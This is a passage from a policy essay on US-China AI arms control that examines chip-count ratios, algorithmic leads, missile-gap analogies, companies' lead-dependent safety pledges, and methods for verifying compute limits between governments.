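| American lead in algorithms | If algorithms improve threefold a year | If they improve sixfold a year |
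|---|---|---|
| None | 5:1 | 5:1 |
| 4 months | 7:1 | 9:1 |
| 7 months | 9.5:1 | 14:1 |
| 9 months | 11:1 | 19:1 |

The leads of four to nine months match most recent estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones. But these ratios are high-end estimates, because they treat the whole model lag as a lag in algorithms. Chinese companies also have fewer chips, which alone would put their models behind, so multiplying the chip ratio by the full lag counts the hardware twice. If the compute used to train the best models grows fourfold a year while algorithms improve threefold, the two together are worth a twelvefold increase in compute each year. A developer with a fifth of the leader's training compute and equally good algorithms would then be almost eight months behind. Hardware would explain the entire seven-month lag, and the effective ratio would still be 5:1.

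A lead in algorithms can also disappear while each side's supply of chips stays the same. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which used extra computing time to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods when it released o1 in September 2024, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. DeepSeek matched it with R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, argue that the American lead had until then rested largely on chips and data, and that o1 moved the contest to algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate. R1 supports this, but it is only one case, and the gap on Epoch's index grew again during 2025.

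In a negotiation over a ratio, China could cite the American lead in algorithms to ask for more chips. If the effective ratio were 9.5:1, China would need 38 units instead of 20 to bring it down to 5:1. But Beijing would have to argue that Chinese models were well behind, while its state newspapers report that those models have almost caught up. American officials who boast about their lead would supply evidence for the Chinese claim. Washington could answer that a lead in algorithms is temporary and that extra chips would last for years.

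Under a freeze on the number of chips, the same chips could still do more as algorithms improved. If algorithms improved threefold each year, China's 20 units could do as much after about 18 months as America's 100 could on the day of signature. America's units could also do more by then, so the ratio might stay the same. But a government that wanted the freeze because it feared a particular capability, such as automated hacking, would only have delayed that capability.

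### Figures that go out of date during the talks

The two sides signed SALT II four and a half years after agreeing on its main terms. In 1972 Soviet yards were producing eight or nine missile submarines a year, so a count of them stayed roughly right for months. At a growth rate of 2.6 times a year, the United States would go from 100 units to 260 during one year of talks. It would add 10 units, the amount in dispute, in the first five weeks.

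This makes the date of a freeze as important as the count. If negotiators used figures from the first day of the talks, American companies would have to switch off 160 units they had bought since then. If they used figures from the day of signing, each side would have a reason to buy as many chips as it could before that day. Companies might do so without government instruction, because a freeze would make their existing chips more valuable.

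A fixed ratio keeps matching the real balance only if both stocks grow at the same rate. Suppose the United States starts with 100 units and China with 20, and the American stock multiplies by 2.6 each year while the Chinese stock doubles. After two years, the United States has 676 units and China has 80, a ratio of about 8.5:1. A 5:1 formula that matched the balance when talks began would now allow China 135 units, 55 more than it has. American negotiators would probably want to renegotiate the ratio, and Chinese negotiators would want to keep it.

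The balance can also change when a government changes its rules. If Washington's November 2026 restriction on remote access to foreign data centres works, an October baseline that counted chips by user would be wrong by December.

### Is AI another missile gap?

Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued in 2022 that Americans had twice sprinted in arms races that were not taking place, and might do so again with AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published a short version of the argument, *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*. In the first case, physicists urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany was building one, but in June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme, which his armaments chief and the physicists involved expected to take three to four years. The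 second was the missile build-up that followed the missile gap alarm, although the Soviet Union had only about a tenth as many ICBMs as the United States in 1961.

Belfield thinks both sprints mainly brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner. He fears that people who worry about AI safety could make the same mistake. If they thought a rival had even a one-in-ten chance of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, they might campaign for a sprint of their own. He wants them to be highly confident that the rival is sprinting before they campaign for one, and to be suspicious when officials insist on secrecy.

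The argument has several weaknesses, some of which Belfield acknowledges. He accepts that the physicists were arguably right to act on what they knew at the time. He also notes that American officials made the opposite error when they thought the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, and Wohlstetter's count of missile forecasts from the 1960s contains many more underestimates. The Soviet Union had tested an ICBM before the missile gap alarm, so American fears may have hastened deployment but did not cause the weapon's development. Better information also doesn't necessarily stop a sprint that has started. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, promptly left the Manhattan Project after learning in 1944 that there was no German bomb programme, and the United States kept building missiles after 1961.

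Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, offers a more direct objection. He warned in a 2024 essay that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI and that the survival of the free world was at stake, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. If he is right, evidence that China is not racing to build AGI today is only temporarily reassuring. He later started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, so he has a financial interest in a large American build-up, though his forecast could still be correct.

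The comparison with the missile gap is also limited because American analysts could not buy an SS-6 missile and test it, whereas anyone can try out a Chinese AI model. A bluff like Khrushchev's about a released product would not last long. The Bulletin quotes the AI expert Missy Cummings as warning that AI advances are relatively easy for an adversary to fake. Her warning applies better to military systems and unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test.

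Most measures put the United States ahead in AI, whereas the missile gap was a false belief that it was behind. The AI equivalent would be a false belief that China was about to overtake it, and some people have promoted such a belief. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He wanted billions of dollars from the government to keep pace, and one official concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

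Private companies also own most of the chips and know the most about how they use them. The Soviet government knew how many missiles it had, so a false declaration would have been a lie. The Chinese government may not know how many smuggled chips are in the country, because companies have some reason to hide them from officials who want companies to buy Chinese chips. China's declaration of 20 units in the opening example could therefore be an honest mistake. Each government would have to investigate its own companies before it could give the other a reliable figure.

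The closest parallel to the missile gap may be in assumptions about the rival's intentions. American analysts assumed that Moscow would build as many missiles as its factories could make, and many people in Washington assume that Beijing is racing to AGI. Transformer finds little sign of this in official Chinese documents. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through existing industries. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI, and the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute.

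This evidence is useful but incomplete. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and a government with a secret programme would leave it out of a published plan. But if Transformer is right, a limit on the largest training runs might set Beijing back less than Washington assumes, and Beijing might accept it in return for a fairly small concession. Americans who assume that China is racing to build AGI would have no reason to find out whether Beijing would accept such a deal.

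Estimates of the lead also matter less if being ahead brings only a temporary advantage. Arbel and Tokson argue that the AI race has no finish line and that methods leak so quickly that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its rivals too. They accept that leads can last for decades in some industries, such as the most advanced chipmaking machines, that depend on factories and unwritten skills. An AI able to improve itself might turn a small lead into a permanent one, but they expect that limits on hardware and electricity would let competitors catch up, though nobody has yet been able to test this. A government that agreed with them would expect to lose less from a limit. One that expected the first self-improving system to secure a permanent lead might refuse a limit even if it trusted every estimate of who was ahead.

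### Restraint that depends on a lead

Beliefs about who is ahead already affect what AI companies promise to do. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy set out the safeguards it would need at each level of capability. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

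*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes significant responsibility for the change, says the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But it also acknowledges that Anthropic had made it easy to think the company was promising to pause on its own.

The reasoning is understandable, since a careful company that stops may hand the lead to a less careful one, but it makes safety depend on an estimate that is easy to get wrong. A company knows its own unreleased models but usually sees only its rivals' released ones. If it compares the two, it will overestimate its lead. If it assumes its rivals have something better in reserve, it may underestimate its lead and keep going when it could have stopped. If two companies both make this second mistake, both will refuse to pause, much like the two states in the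 earlier example that each believed the other had 130 missiles.

A pause also shrinks the lead that permits it. Suppose a company is seven months ahead and considers three months a significant lead. If its rival keeps working at the same pace, the company can pause for about four months before its lead falls to three. That rival may be American, so the company could lose its reason to pause even if the gap between the United States and China stayed the same.

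Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a way around this in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. The Indian news agency ANI reported his three steps in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate its pace, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. A company can take this step alone, because an evaluator can examine it without knowing how far behind its competitors are. Coordinating pace is harder, because each participant will want to know what the others would gain from the delay.

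Anthropic still wants the United States to stay ahead. In *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, Anthropic says democracies hold a substantial lead in compute and must not squander it. Transformer describes a 2024 essay by Amodei in which a group of allied countries would advance quickly, deny their rivals chips, and then offer them a share of the benefits in return for political change. Someone who holds this view could support a freeze that preserved the American lead, but an equal ceiling would remove the lead that makes restraint seem safe. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, so the policy it recommends would help its business.

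### "Because we are in the lead"

US officials have been unusually open about how the balance affects diplomacy. On 14 May 2026, during President Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries could discuss AI "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). He didn't think the same talks would be happening if China had such a lead. He also called the Chinese "substantially behind us" (The Sun Daily, 2026, *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks*). In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

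American leaders also cite the US lead as a reason not to limit AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November he opposed global rules that might constrain the technology.

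Bessent may be right that a lead makes Washington more willing to talk, but China might still refuse a limit while it is behind. The Soviet Union refused a freeze from that position in 1964. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. This is the bargaining model's unfavourable case, in which both sides expect to do well from the competition. McGuire is an American observer, though, and Chinese leaders have not said publicly what terms they would accept.

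Official Chinese statements about the talks mention safety but say little about who leads. In Shenzhen, President Xi Jinping said the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and keep it always under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese foreign and commerce ministries also objected to the new American restrictions on remote access to chips. Beijing sees Washington as asking for cooperation on safety while trying to widen the AI gap.

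The main diplomatic result so far is a dialogue that the two governments announced after Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", while the Chinese government calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are otherwise almost the same in substance. The two countries would exchange views on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in or by November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

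On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he announced after the Shenzhen summit that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said competition would not affect this agreement. In the same interview he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

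As of late November 2026, the United States and China are not publicly known to be negotiating a ratio or freeze on AI, so a disputed baseline can't be blocking one. Washington has declined to limit AI because it wants to stay ahead, and it would have the same reason even if both governments agreed on how many chips each side has. The measures they have agreed on need no baseline, since a promise to keep humans in control or to report an accident applies equally to the leader and the follower.

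Even the incident channel requires information that the governments may not have. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each country would first need a system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. A limit on compute would require companies to report much more, including how many chips they own, where the chips are and who rents them.

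## Could the two governments agree on a measurement, or do without one?

The United States and China could probably agree on a rough count of AI chips within a few years if both wanted one. Agreeing on a measure of what their models can do would be much harder, but some limits don't require either measure.

A working paper from the research organisation RAND, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides verification into two tasks, confirming that a government's declarations are true and making sure they leave nothing out. The second task matters more for China's baseline because so much of the uncertainty is about smuggled chips.

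### Declarations, inspectors and chips that report

Each government could declare how many chips it has, and the other could compare the total with production and sales records. If a country has made or imported 1.5 million chips, scrapped 100,000 and declares 1.2 million, 200,000 are unaccounted for.

The method's accuracy depends on the records. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. That is half the central estimate for all such chips in China, so public records alone could not establish China's baseline.

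Governments could measure more accurately by requiring suppliers to disclose their records. Only three companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors. But China also makes its own chips, and estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 ranged from 200,000 to 1 million chips. Washington would need Huawei's factory records, which Beijing has reason to withhold because they would also show how well American export controls were working.

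Scher and Thiergart (2025) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could also visit data centres and count the chips. This needs no new technology, and the remaining error comes mainly from undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten find that smaller sites are much harder to spot. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on a fairly small building. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

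A program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis. The threshold also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

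*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could put the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips under the sea, though only if demanding conditions were met. Satellites could probably follow the construction but would struggle to find the finished site. Underground sites would be easier to maintain and to build in secret, but they might be easier to find once finished. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replying to the objection that countries would cheat, lists other ways to catch them, including supplier audits, power records and whistleblowers.

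These errors are tolerable for a ratio or a ceiling. To keep 660,000 smuggled H100e in sites of fewer than 10,000 each, China would need at least 67 sites, and staff at any of them might talk. If inspectors also tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden stocks only once, at the start.

A third method is to estimate a chip's location from how quickly it replies to a message. A server at a known place sends the message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the reply came from at most 1,000 kilometres away. That is often enough to identify the country but not the building. An owner can disconnect a chip, or perhaps extract its key and use it to reply from somewhere else.

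China would have to trust reporting features in American chips, and the United States would have to trust those in Huawei's. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers as one of the severe security problems with any check built into a chip. Wasil and colleagues warned in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that some methods of this kind needed more research and that nobody yet knew how well they would work in practice.

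### Testing the models together

Joint tests would measure what governments care about most. CAISI and UK AISI already test Chinese open-weight models together, but the United States and China would need each other's cooperation to test unreleased models.

The main difficulty is knowing which model the other side has submitted, since a developer could submit last year's and withhold its best. To rule this out, inspectors would have to know what the developer had used its chips for, so a trustworthy model test requires much of the same monitoring as a limit on chips. Even with the right model, the two governments would still have to agree on which tests to use and how much each counts. CAISI and DeepSeek disagreed about these choices.

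Testing also carries risks for the side whose model is tested. A rival can learn what it might face from the model's results on cyberattack tasks, and anyone with full access to the model might steal it. An article in Lawfare proposes cryptographic methods that run an agreed test on a private model and reveal only the result, with proof that the right test was run on the right data. These methods could protect the model, but the result would still reveal a strength or a weakness.

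Joint testing might therefore work better for checking safeguards than for deciding who is ahead. If both governments want to know whether a model refuses to help make a biological weapon, they don't need to combine that result with mathematics scores into a single number.

### A cap on the largest training run

A cap on single training runs applies equally to both countries, whatever each owns, much as the 150-kiloton limit applied to every nuclear test. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at MIRI, includes a draft treaty with such a cap. MIRI believes that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone, so the draft is strict. It bans training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and requires approval and monitoring for smaller runs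 above $10^{22}$. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored site.

Other proposals set the ban at $10^{25}$ or $10^{27}$ operations. A lower cap requires inspectors to search more thoroughly, because a large hidden cluster can exceed it quickly. The table assumes that each H100 performs $10^{15}$ useful operations per second, about half its 8-bit maximum.

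| Hidden H100s | Time to reach $10^{24}$ operations | Time to reach $10^{25}$ | Time to reach $10^{27}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

To enforce a cap of $10^{27}$, inspectors would mainly need to find sites with tens of thousands of chips, which satellites can often spot. A cap of $10^{24}$ would require them to find sites with 1,000 chips or fewer. So a strict cap avoids an argument about the baseline but needs a more complete search for hidden chips than a ratio does, because a secret stock of 1,000 chips would hardly change a ratio between stocks of millions.

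A cap on training also leaves other ways to gain an advantage. The side with more chips can still run more copies of its models. Developers can get more from a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and better algorithms raise what a permitted training run can achieve. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some AI research, which is harder to monitor than chips. They estimate that DeepSeek's R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, four times their cap, so the draft would forbid new training on the scale of early 2025. They acknowledge that it would also give up the American lead, which is probably the hardest part to get accepted in Washington.

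### Warnings, conduct, high ceilings and short terms

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a weaker rule. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it, but could make the run as large as it liked. This would make surprises less likely without requiring either country to slow down. A government that thought its lead would become permanent would still refuse, because advance notice would help its rival respond.

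Rules on conduct and safeguards also work without a baseline. For example, Baker and colleagues suggest that developers might have to test whether a model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and deal with any serious risk before releasing it widely. Such a rule wouldn't control the pace of the competition. It may also fail to reduce the risk, since confirming that a developer ran the test doesn't show that the test was good.

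Another option is an equal ceiling well above what either side has. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute, China has 20 or 30, and the ceiling is 200. Neither side has to scrap anything, and inspectors can confirm that both are below 200 without settling whether China has 20 or 30. If both stocks grow 2.6 times a year, the United States reaches the ceiling in about nine months and China in 24 to 29. The agreement therefore limits neither side at first, and then only the United States for more than a year. The United States would still give up its lead, but later than under a lower ceiling.

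A short agreement with a scheduled recount limits the damage from a bad baseline. If the two governments freeze their stocks for a year and China has hidden 10 units, it keeps that advantage only until inspectors find them or the freeze expires. The recount also lets each government check the other's first declaration before it accepts deeper limits. But a short agreement provides less predictability. Companies might order chips for delivery the day after the freeze ends, and either side could threaten not to renew unless it got better terms.

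A first agreement could also give governments time to develop better checks. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes simple measures, such as wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, that would make training difficult in a data centre allowed only to run existing models. Its author guesses that these would take about a year to install and that developers would need at least another year to get around them. If so, governments would have about two years to develop better checks, though rapid AI-driven research could shorten that.

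### What Fearon, Vaynman and Volpe expect

In September 2025, RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). In one chapter, James Fearon, whose work on war is the basis for the bargaining range, argues that AGI would not let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed rival or coerce it on vital interests. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons all at once, in an operation it could never rehearse. Otherwise, it would need a nearly perfect defence, and even then the rival could smuggle in a bomb.

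If Fearon is right, reaching AGI first is worth less than many people assume, and a disputed lead should be less of an obstacle to a deal. In the earlier bargaining example, A and B could not agree when the race would cost each of them 0.05 of what was at stake, but they could when it would cost 0.10. If the prize is worth half as much and the race costs the same, that cost doubles as a share of the prize, so A and B could reach a deal while still disagreeing about who was winning.

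This helps only if leaders believe it. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that governments will act on what they expect AGI to do, whether or not they are right. He advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential, though he admits that companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to do so. Fearon concedes that AGI could help a state seize territory its rival considers less than vital, and that China might use better targeting in an attack on Taiwan.

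Fearon also thinks the two countries may share an interest in keeping AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, as the superpowers did in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. China and the US could cooperate on this without agreeing on who is ahead. But he expects monitoring to be very difficult, because the same research has large civilian benefits.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic about limiting AI itself. They place it in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look almost the same and it is used throughout the economy. Inspectors who examined an AI model closely enough to know its purpose might also learn its algorithms, its training data and how the military used it, whereas inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's conventional forces. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for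 an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites.

They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems or run them on separate hardware. Companies might join because governments are large customers and exclusion would be expensive. American chemical companies, for example, stood to lose up to $600 million a year if they were left outside the Chemical Weapons Convention.

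The cartel would set no numerical limits, so it needs no baseline. But a state could build military systems without the markers, and an inspector might mistake them for civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the idea works only if cheating brings only a small, short-lived advantage and getting AGI first does not let a state eliminate its rivals. They expect the leading countries to reach major milestones at nearly the same time. A government that expected to be far ahead, or feared being far behind, would have less reason to join, so the cartel still depends on what governments believe about who is ahead.

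### Does inspection expose too much?

Daley extends the sceptics' case by describing a vicious circle. Records that show how chips are connected and used would also show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where its weak points are and which sites do security work. A rival could store those records and analyse them years later with better AI. The inspected side fears this and hands over less, which leaves more doubt. Opponents at home then use the doubt to demand more intrusive inspection, which increases the fear of spying.

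This is a serious objection to checking what models are for, but a weaker one to counting chips. An agreement on total compute can count military and civilian chips together, so inspectors don't have to tell them apart. The inspectors would still learn where the chips were. The governments could exempt a fixed number of chips at secret sites, but this would make the count less accurate.

Miles Brundage, who also contributed to the RAND and Perry World House collection, thinks inspectors could feasibly check the most advanced AI systems but not every small one. A chip can do only so many operations per second, so inspectors can compare the work a company reports with what its chips could have done. Brundage calls the unexplained difference "dark compute" and wants to reduce it to an acceptable level. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think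 that with serious effort governments could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years.

Much of the technology for checking compliance is still missing. Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate methods, and say that three of them (whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work) could start fairly soon. The other three rely on security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. A determined state could probably evade these until engineers solve a long list of problems. Cryptographic methods that protect secrets are also at an early stage. Daley cites a successful demonstration on six narrow tasks, but it did not show that the methods would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

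Sceptics are also right that nobody can count capability directly. Daley defends training compute as a useful warning sign for now, but expects that negotiators will have to revise what they monitor. But weapons treaties have always counted something simpler than military strength. A chip count would not have to capture everything a model can do if both governments preferred the resulting limit to no limit.

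Even with better instruments, the two governments would have to decide how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements. A Senate minority that opposed an AI agreement could likewise object that inspectors might miss a hidden computing cluster.

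Daley therefore wants experts from both countries to test verification methods together before their governments settle their positions. An international group of scientists spent two decades doing this for the nuclear test ban, but AI is moving far too fast for that timescale. The work could start unofficially, though few people are doing it. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, by nacicankaya, describes a workshop on verifying AI treaties, billed as the first of its kind, that about 40 people attended. Official cooperation may not go much further soon. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told a panel that the dialogue and incident channel agreed in September may be close to the most the relationship allows.
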